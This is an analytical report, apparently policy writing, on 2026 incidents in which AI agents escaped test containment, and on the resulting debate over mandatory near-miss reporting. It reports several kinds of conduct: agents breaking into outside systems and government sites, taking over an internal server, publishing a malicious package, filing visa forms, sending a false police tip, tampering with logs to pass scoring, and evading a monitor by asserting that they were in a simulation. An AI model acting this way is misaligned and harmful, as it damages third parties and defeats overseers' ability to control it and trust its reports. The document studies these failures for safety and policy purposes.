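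OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July inside the company's research systems, where agents were by then breaking into its own infrastructure. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company.

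They asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only some of the records, and they identified the agents by comparing them. They were also lucky, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about a different intrusion. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, Hugging Face might have had to trace them from a server name.

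### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents through a server meant only for distributing software. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

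By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it, which they had first gained on 26 June. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

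OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May. The warning did not reach the right people within OpenAI, while in 1974 United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached other airlines.

These were containment failures and precursors, and the June takeover was close to a near miss because it gave agents control of a server between them and the internet. OpenAI's investigators later found that in May agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials and set up a page on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Still, an outside safety body that knew all this on 6 July would have had good reason to ask why the tests were restarting so soon.

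### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside investigators study how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

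OpenAI decided which period the investigation would cover. Greenblatt's summary (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, while Redwood Research's web version (2026) gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the unauthorised internet use that staff saw in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators were therefore better able to explain what the agents did than to judge how OpenAI had handled the early warnings.

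OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it. Other outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI's lawyers. The outside scrutiny went beyond what the law required and produced useful findings, but OpenAI had more control over it than an airline would have over an NTSB investigation, since an airline can't tell the NTSB which week to examine.

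### Below California's threshold

California's reporting duty had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the threshold in SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require serious harm.

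The fourth, on models that deceive their developer, comes closer. Greenblatt describes agents trying to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept their cheating. But that clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer judges for itself whether it does. OpenAI publicly called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, but a developer can take an event that seriously and still not be required to report it.

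European law was less clear, because the AI Act exempts some testing before release. By mid-October, Euronews had reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

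OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have been online. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

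Even a law requiring victims to report would therefore have missed these events. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database and obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. If data-breach laws required the company to notify anyone, it could not have done so until it received Anthropic's message.

Nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed at the time either, although each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In one case Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it before the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic learned of this only when it searched its logs.

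The first search also missed a set of tests that had been online, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR. During these tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in an assessment published after 31 August.

Anthropic then widened the search from 141,006 test runs to about 481 million records of model activity. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is moderately reassuring, but the reviewer was another version of the model under investigation.

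Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Relying on a model's own explanation is like relying on a pilot's account of an incident instead of radar data. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

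The later assessment also corrected the July account. Anthropic had described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude said it believed it was in a simulation. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Anthropic voluntarily did much the same as airlines and pipeline operators, which file a quick first report and correct it later. It also agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, which can be extended and can examine records from outside the period of the incidents.

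### Rates from two sets of tests

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes. According to the American broadcaster KRDO, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Most of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest used an OpenAI model. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

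Both the institute and Anthropic published a denominator, which is rare for AI incidents, so an outsider can calculate two rates.

| Tests | Runs with an event | Runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 | 8.2 per cent |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004 per cent |

The institute's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but the two rates don't show how dangerous the tests were relative to each other, because they count different things. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it. The institute also counted unsanctioned actions that targeted somebody, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Dividing Anthropic's seven known break-in runs by the 481 million records in its wider search would give an even smaller but meaningless number, because most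 of those records had nothing to do with hacking.

### Government websites

OpenAI also kept searching, and within days of its first announcement it said it had found three more incidents, according to CBS News. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything at the Commission.

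Outsiders found some of this activity without access to OpenAI's logs. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce came across traces of the agents on the open web and alerted the company. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, failed attempt to hack an Education Department website. It also listed activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states.

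Transluce could not confidently attribute all of the activity to OpenAI. An outsider may be able to see that an agent misused a website, but usually needs the developer's records to identify the agent. Those records would also show how many similar attempts left no public trace.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it considered much less severe than the break-ins. Its agents had submitted 20 temporary visa applications through the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the forms were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice versions of websites failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), officials had not processed any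 of the applications when the problem came to light.

The 19 August applications came after Anthropic had published its first three incidents and stopped its hacking tests. The agents involved were not being tested on hacking, so stopping those tests did not affect them.

Another agent sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the agent submitted the tip on 18 July and that investigators never received it because the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

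Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved because some of them asked it to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The public learned further details of the murder tip because the police issued their own statement. IANS also identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. State laws that define frontier models by computing power might not cover such a model, even if they required reports of harmless incidents.

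Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, which then told AI companies to disclose such behaviour immediately. Anthropic also cut off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### Incidents inside technical papers

Some containment failures were public for months before many people noticed. *Let It Flow*, a paper that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba posted on 31 December 2025, describes one that happened while they were training an agent called ROME. The agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall issued alerts, which staff first treated as an ordinary security problem. They then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's training records. The account takes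 up only a small part of the long paper, and the press did not cover it widely until March 2026.

Anthropic disclosed a similar event on 7 April 2026. A model that had been instructed to escape a test environment went further than asked and posted details of how it had escaped on several public websites. The AI Incident Database (2026) did not create an entry until 30 July, 114 days later. Its editors note that press coverage had mostly concerned the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on the same day the entry appeared, so renewed interest in containment may have prompted the editors to revisit the April event.

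### Dates and lags

The table lists the main events in the order they began. "Probably not" in the last column means that California's SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Those affected told | Public told | Report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME agent | By December 2025 | Alibaba's firewall and staff | Alibaba was the known victim | 31 December 2025 | SB 53's duty had not begun |
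| Break-in by early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | By the time of publication | After 31 August | Probably not |
| Three other Claude break-ins | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | 30 July | Probably not |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, by 9 October | By 10 October | 9 October | Probably not |
| Takeover of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | Software maker, 6 July | By 26 August | Probably not |
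| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | California said no; unclear in the EU |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Probably not |

Five of these events, with OpenAI's unauthorised internet use in May, have dates precise enough to estimate how long detection took.

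| Event | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents online without permission, 26 May | About the same time | Up to 92 days |
| Takeover of OpenAI's server, 26 June | 9 days | Up to 52 days |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Earliest of the three Claude break-ins, April | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Claude break-in, January | 182 to 242 days | Uncertain |
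| False murder tip, 18 July | 72 days | 11 days |

Anthropic and OpenAI usually disclosed incidents fairly quickly once they knew that their agents had affected an outside organisation. They took 1, 6 and 11 days, which would all have met California's 15-day deadline if the events had been reportable. Most of the time between incident and disclosure passed before anyone at the company knew, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have changed that.

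By contrast, OpenAI staff noticed the company's two internal events within days, but the public did not get a full account until the end of August, after the same problem had led to a breach of another company. A duty to report only harm to outsiders would not have covered either event.

### What the earlier silence was worth

When Anthropic began its search on 23 July, the public record contained no break-ins by Claude during its hacking tests, although at least four had already happened. The search raised the published count to three on 30 July and to four after August. In terms of the counting identity, the share of events detected rose from nearly zero to something much higher. A graph of the published count would therefore show a sharp deterioration that summer whether the true event rate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

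A simple calculation shows how little the silence was worth. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer has had no break-ins or four, and the developer publishes every break-in it notices. If it has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that four would all go unnoticed is:

**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81 per cent**

A developer that had four break-ins is then almost as likely to have an empty incident record as one that had none. An empty record should raise an outsider's confidence that there were no break-ins only from 50 to 55 per cent. If the developer notices 90 per cent of break-ins, the chance of missing all four falls to 1 in 10,000, and an empty record becomes very strong evidence that there were none.

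A developer that keeps its logs can apply today's monitor to last year's agents, so that incidents from both periods are defined and detected in the same way. Most industrial records don't allow this. An air traffic controller in 2007, for example, could not go back and watch every runway again with better equipment. OpenAI rechecked its logs in this way for a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. This finding is better evidence of growing danger than the number of incidents announced that summer.

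Outsiders can't repeat these searches because the developers hold the logs. The number of disclosures is also an unreliable way to compare companies. A developer that never searched its records could report no break-ins and look safer than Anthropic, which searched twice and found four.

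## The dispute over compulsory near-miss reports for AI, August to December 2026

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it became law, but by August 2026 it wanted the state to require more reports. On 21 August, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it became the first major developer to ask the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Over the next three months, a think tank, three federal agencies, California's government and a committee of British MPs also proposed more reporting. The proposals differ on whether companies should have to report near misses and on who should see the reports.

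### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", developers would have to report some near misses. For example, a developer would probably have to report an agent that obtained a working password to a hospital's patient records, even if an engineer stopped the agent before it logged in.

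The definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach in July, so OpenAI's amendment would have required a report of it, but several other events of 2026 fall outside the definition. The amendment probably would not have required a report when agents took over OpenAI's own software server in June, because they did not need to get past anyone else's security. The definition also leaves out Anthropic's visa applications and false murder tip, which exposed nobody's confidential information. The amendment is still a reasonable first step, and it matches McGregor's advice that governments start with security incidents.

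### A confidential exchange run by industry

Two weeks earlier the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, had asked for comments on a draft voluntary scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would notify affected parties, look for safeguards that kept failing and publish recommendations (Tarre, 2026, *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules*).

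Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped to draft the proposal. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) raises a worry about one company's influence. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation in September should ease that worry.

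Unlike the American state laws, SAFE could collect reports from companies that use agents as well as those that train models. Some of these companies could also report how many agent sessions they run, which would provide a denominator for incident rates. Uber's monitoring system, for example, handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

But SAFE would not replace a duty to report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. SAFE is information sharing, so a company that shared nothing would not be breaking the law.

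Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported an accidental airspace violation to NASA, supports the idea but objects to who would run it. NASA is a public body that cannot punish pilots and has no stake in an airline's sales, whereas SAFE's participants would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. Exceptions would be narrow and time-limited, and the company involved would not decide on them alone.

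A reader commenting on the article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake on radar, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no similar way to see theirs. Accascina called this a good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common system of record.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI wants the law to require much more. Its policy brief of 18 September, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends:

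1. making near misses reportable
2. covering events that happen while a company trains, tests or uses its own models
3. having independent investigators examine serious cases, including near misses
4. making it easier to trace an agent to its developer
5. specifying which data developers must preserve
6. testing safe harbours that reward early, candid reports
7. requiring developers to plan fixes, checking that they make them, and sharing the lessons across the industry

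The fourth and fifth recommendations would have helped in July, when Hugging Face had traces of an intruding agent but could not tell whose it was. The third would prevent developers from choosing which days an investigation covers, which OpenAI did. None of the seven would give outsiders a count of incidents by company, so even if all of them became law, an investor might still be unable to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

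GovAI also found gaps in European law. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. It adds that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding.

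### The federal definition of a near miss

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

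Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an accord with the White House that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but it does not have the force of law. A company that wants federal contracts may well treat the task force's demand as mandatory anyway.

In the same month the government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also defines two kinds of event, using the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI.

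- An **SI control incident** occurs when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" undermine the rules or safeguards that its operator uses to define the task or keep humans in control.
- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose a hospital confines an agent to a test copy of its records. If the agent finds a password and enters the live records, that is a control incident even if the agent changes nothing. If it tries the password and the login fails, that is probably a near miss. If a malicious email tricked the agent into logging in, that would count under the practices as an instructed action and not primarily as a control incident.

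The federal definition of an incident does not require harm, so it covers most events that an airline or a pipeline operator would call near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face, the takeover of OpenAI's server and the visa applications all appear to qualify as incidents. A federal near miss is an earlier stage, when the agent has not yet got past a control. A law that made only federal "incidents" reportable would therefore be far broader than SB 53, even if it left out near misses.

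Researchers also define these words differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. So it is unclear whether a promise to expand "incident reporting" covers near misses until someone defines "incident".

### California and the House of Commons in November

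California's next proposals came from *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Newsom issued on 18 September. The order cites AI agents that worked alone or together to defeat companies' security. It also revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments.

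The effect of the first recommendation depends on the reporting threshold. An expansion that kept SB 53's injury requirement would still miss nearly all the containment failures of 2026. The legislature would have to amend the law, and Newsom's successor would have to sign any amendment because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

On the same day, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, and the sixth is the absence of mandatory incident reporting. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which the MPs say does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Britain has no frontier AI safety legislation to amend, so Parliament would have to pass a new law to require reporting.

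The committee first heard evidence on 13 October, from witnesses including former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed its report four weeks later. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee had already asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to events like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate.

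None of these proposals had become a legal duty by early December.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Would it cover events that harmed nobody? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Early August | Yes | Draft of a voluntary scheme |
| OpenAI's request | 21 August | Some, if they threatened a third party's confidential information | Request to California |
| GovAI's recommendations | 18 September | Yes | Advice |
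| White House task force's demand | 9 October | Apparently, since the visa applications prompted it | Demand without a clear legal basis |
| Federal key practices | October | Yes | Voluntary |
| California's recommendations | 18 November | Depends on the new threshold | Advice, which needs legislation |
| *Guardrails for growth* | 18 November | Depends on the definition | Advice to the British government |

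The binding rules were still California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that no AI breakout had clearly met the three states' definition.

### Three positions

The case for compulsory near-miss reports rests largely on how companies behaved without them. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the company waited a month to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Voluntary disclosure also makes companies that search their logs look worse than those that don't, and requiring every developer to report would remove most of that disadvantage.

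Supporters of confidential reporting with a safe harbour care most about learning why things went wrong. A regulator can compel a company to report that an agent escaped at 2 a.m., but it cannot easily compel an engineer to explain that nobody read the alerts because they had so often been wrong. People volunteer such details when they trust the recipient. A confidential scheme can also start without new legislation and accept reports from companies in any country, which matters because AI changes every few months.

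A third group would require reports only for serious harm. One supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggested making reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and voluntary for near misses. Deaths and blackouts are hard to hide and fairly easy to define, and a small agency could investigate each one properly without sorting through thousands of failed logins to find them. But a regulator using this approach in 2026 would probably have received no reports of the break-ins.

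### Compulsion and candour

The best argument against compulsory reporting is that it can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that searches 481 million records takes on a legal risk it could avoid by searching less. If the law also covered near misses, each extra monitor would produce more things to report, and some companies might respond by using fewer monitors.

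This could happen, but the remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, and GovAI for a duty to preserve data. An airline cannot escape its reporting duties by switching off the flight recorders. Enforcement matters too, since some employers did not report amputations to OSHA.

Compulsory reporting is also less likely to discourage candour when a company files the facts and its staff explain them separately. A compulsory report could be limited to the time, the model, the control that failed and the systems the agent reached. Engineers could then tell a confidential body why they thought the agent was harmless. Aviation has used this arrangement since 1976, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI.

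The voluntary half would probably not collect many near misses alone, judging by the no-blame scheme at the Dutch chemical plant.

Voluntary disclosure can work well when somebody else knows what happened. In October the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

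Both organisations published frank accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory's included a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that documents like these will shape regulation, much as insurers' ship surveys and electrical tests came before government safety rules. But Neely points out that the two organisations were honest because each was certain the other would publish. If an agent escapes and touches nobody else's systems, there is no second party to write an account, so the November accounts are weak evidence that companies would volunteer their near misses.

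### Classifying the same event alike

Reports are comparable only if two companies would classify the same event the same way. The table applies SB 53, OpenAI's proposed wording and the federal definitions to five events, the last two of which are hypothetical.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's wording | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Not reportable, according to the state | Yes | Control incident |
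| Takeover of OpenAI's own server | Probably not | Probably not | Control incident |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Probably not | No | Probably a control incident |
| A firewall blocks an agent from a forbidden website | No | Only if it threatened someone's confidential information | Near miss or nothing, depending on the company |
| A web page tricks an agent into leaking a customer's file | No, at this scale | Arguable | Not primarily a control incident |

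The federal wording works well for the real events but poorly for the blocked website, which two companies could reasonably classify differently. One might call the attempt a near miss because only the firewall stopped it. Another might say there was no foreseeable risk, since firewalls exist to block such attempts and this one did. "Significant" is also a matter of judgement, and the practices tell each organisation to set its own severity scores while listing a severity scale as future work.

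Chemical plants have had the same trouble with releases that "could reasonably" have been catastrophic. An AI regulator could largely avoid this by listing specific events, as the NTSB does, and requiring a report whenever an agent uses a password it was not given, reaches a system outside its permitted list, alters a log or gains administrator control of a server. Such a list would miss new kinds of failure, so it would need a general clause and regular revision. A regulator could test a draft by giving several companies the same twenty written cases and comparing which ones they would report.

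Companies would also have to decide who reports. If a bank's agent runs on another company's model and breaks into a supplier, the bank and the model's developer could both file, and the incident would be counted twice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about the May workshop's findings, still lists responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Giving each event a shared reference number would prevent most duplicates.

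A broad definition also produces many reports. If one in a thousand of Uber's 200,000 daily agent sessions contained a blocked attempt, the company would have about 73,000 events a year, more than two-thirds the number of reports NASA received from all of American aviation in 2023. No agency should want a separate form for each one. Companies could instead report blocked attempts as totals by type, with the number of agent runs, and file individual reports only for specified serious events. Gas utilities already report leaks this way.

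### Attackers and competitors

A detailed report of an escape can help others repeat it. If an agent escaped through an unpatched flaw in widely used software, publishing the method the next day would put every other user of that software at risk. Models might also learn from published accounts how earlier agents avoided their monitors. These are good reasons to delay or redact the technical details.

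These reasons do not justify hiding the number of events. A quarterly table could show that a developer had 12 unauthorised connections in 3 million agent runs without giving an attacker useful information. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. Weeks before publishing its report, OpenAI told the maker of its server software about the flaw its agents had used. The FAA's failure reports and PHMSA's leak counts have named companies for decades without including instructions for sabotage.

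A full incident report might show competitors how a company trains its agents or what it plans to release, and the company could fairly ask to redact those details. It might also want to hide that it compares badly with its competitors, but investors and customers would have the most use for that information. Accascina makes a similar distinction, warning that reputational damage should not quietly be treated as a threat to public safety.

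Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Readers could identify the developer from a detailed enough account of an unusual escape, just as they could identify an offshore rig from a detailed incident report. A confidential scheme would have to publish less detail than NASA does or accept that readers would often guess the company. The hundreds of companies that only use agents would be easier to disguise.

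### Reports as evidence in court

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. In its August report, OpenAI had described how staff noticed related behaviour three times before the breach, an account that would be very useful to a lawyer trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable. Hoefer had argued two weeks before the lawsuit that a report showing what engineers knew, and when, helps prevent the next failure but is just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

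Silence would have protected OpenAI less than it seems, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and a court can order a company to hand over internal messages whether or not it has published a report. Other companies' lawyers may still conclude that OpenAI published too much. Disclosure is riskiest for a company when nobody else has noticed the event, as is the case with most near misses.

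Since the early twentieth century, American law has required railway companies to report accidents to the government and barred the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the events they describe. Another federal statute similarly protects the NTSB's accident reports, although courts admit its investigators' factual findings. Under both laws, an injured passenger can still use witnesses, recordings and company records to prove a claim.

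Legislators could copy the railway rule for AI near misses. Companies would then not have to fear that the report itself would lose them a case, and victims would keep their other evidence. SB 53 contains no such rule. The railway rule covers claims for damages, so a copy of it might not stop a state from using a report to seek penalties.

Who receives a report also matters. Under the Illinois law, a candid account would go directly to the Attorney General, who could sue the developer. Of the three agencies behind the federal practices, NIST has the role closest to NASA's, because it sets standards and does not regulate companies.

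### Why a pilot's immunity does not suit a company

Advocates of an AI safe harbour often cite the narrow waiver that NASA's system offers pilots. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations and does not stop an injured passenger from suing. It also protects the individual pilot, while the airline remains responsible for scheduling, training and maintenance, so it does little to reduce the pressure on the airline to be safe.

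An AI developer is in the airline's position because it decides how much to spend on containment and when to restart a test, and the threat of fines and lawsuits is part of its financial incentive to be cautious. It is also unclear what "inadvertent" means for a company. The engineer misconfigured a server by mistake, but managers chose to resume the tests two days after taking it offline. The FAA's waiver is unavailable to anyone with a violation in the past five years, and a company running millions of agents could become ineligible under such a rule in its first month.

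The incentives also differ. Let *p* be the chance that an event becomes known without a report, *S* the penalty that a prompt report avoids, and *D* the damages and legal costs if the event becomes known. Then:

**expected cost of silence = p × (S + D)**

For most pilots who have hurt nobody, *D* is close to zero, so reporting is the better choice if there is any chance of discovery. A company's *D* can be much larger than its *S*. Suppose *S* is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows per violation, and *D* is $20 million.

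| Chance of discovery | Cost of silence | Cost of a report that leads to lawsuits | Cost of a report that plaintiffs never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.1 million | $20 million | $2.0 million |
| 80% | $16.8 million | $20 million | $16.0 million |

With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, waiving the penalty is far from enough to make an open report worthwhile. Keeping the report from plaintiffs makes reporting $100,000 cheaper than silence, but that saving is trivial for a large developer. If the chance of discovery is 80 per cent, the saving rises to $800,000. A safe harbour for companies would therefore work best alongside a much larger penalty for concealment and independent checks of their logs, which raise the chance of discovery.

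The threat of prosecution adds less pressure than one might expect. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult when an agent acted without instructions. Civil suits such as California's are therefore likely to deter companies more. The public would lose more than it gained if companies received broad immunity from these suits in exchange for reports, at least until somebody outside the company can check whether the reports are complete.

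The pilot's waiver does suit employees of AI companies. An engineer who left a connection open, or told colleagues that a test could continue, is much more like a pilot who misheard a clearance than the company is. A law could forbid employers to dismiss or discipline engineers for promptly reporting an honest mistake, and could let them report to an outside body as well as to a manager. Airlines already run a version of this through their safety action programmes, while remaining liable for what their aircraft do.

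## What outsiders can and cannot count, December 2026

As of December 2026, an outsider can look up how many leaks a gas utility repaired in 2025 and how many miles of pipe it has. Nobody publishes how often an AI developer's agents exceeded their limits that year, or how many agents the developer ran. This gap in public data is wider for some events than others. The table matches six industrial events with their nearest AI counterparts.

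| Industrial event | What outsiders can count | AI counterpart | Who holds the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursion | Recorded incursions, by airport and severity | Containment failure | The developer, and sometimes the victim |
| Equipment failure | Failure reports, by airline | Failure of a safeguard or monitor | The developer |
| Gas pressure above the limit | No published rate by company | A model exceeding its permissions | The developer, or the customer running the agent |
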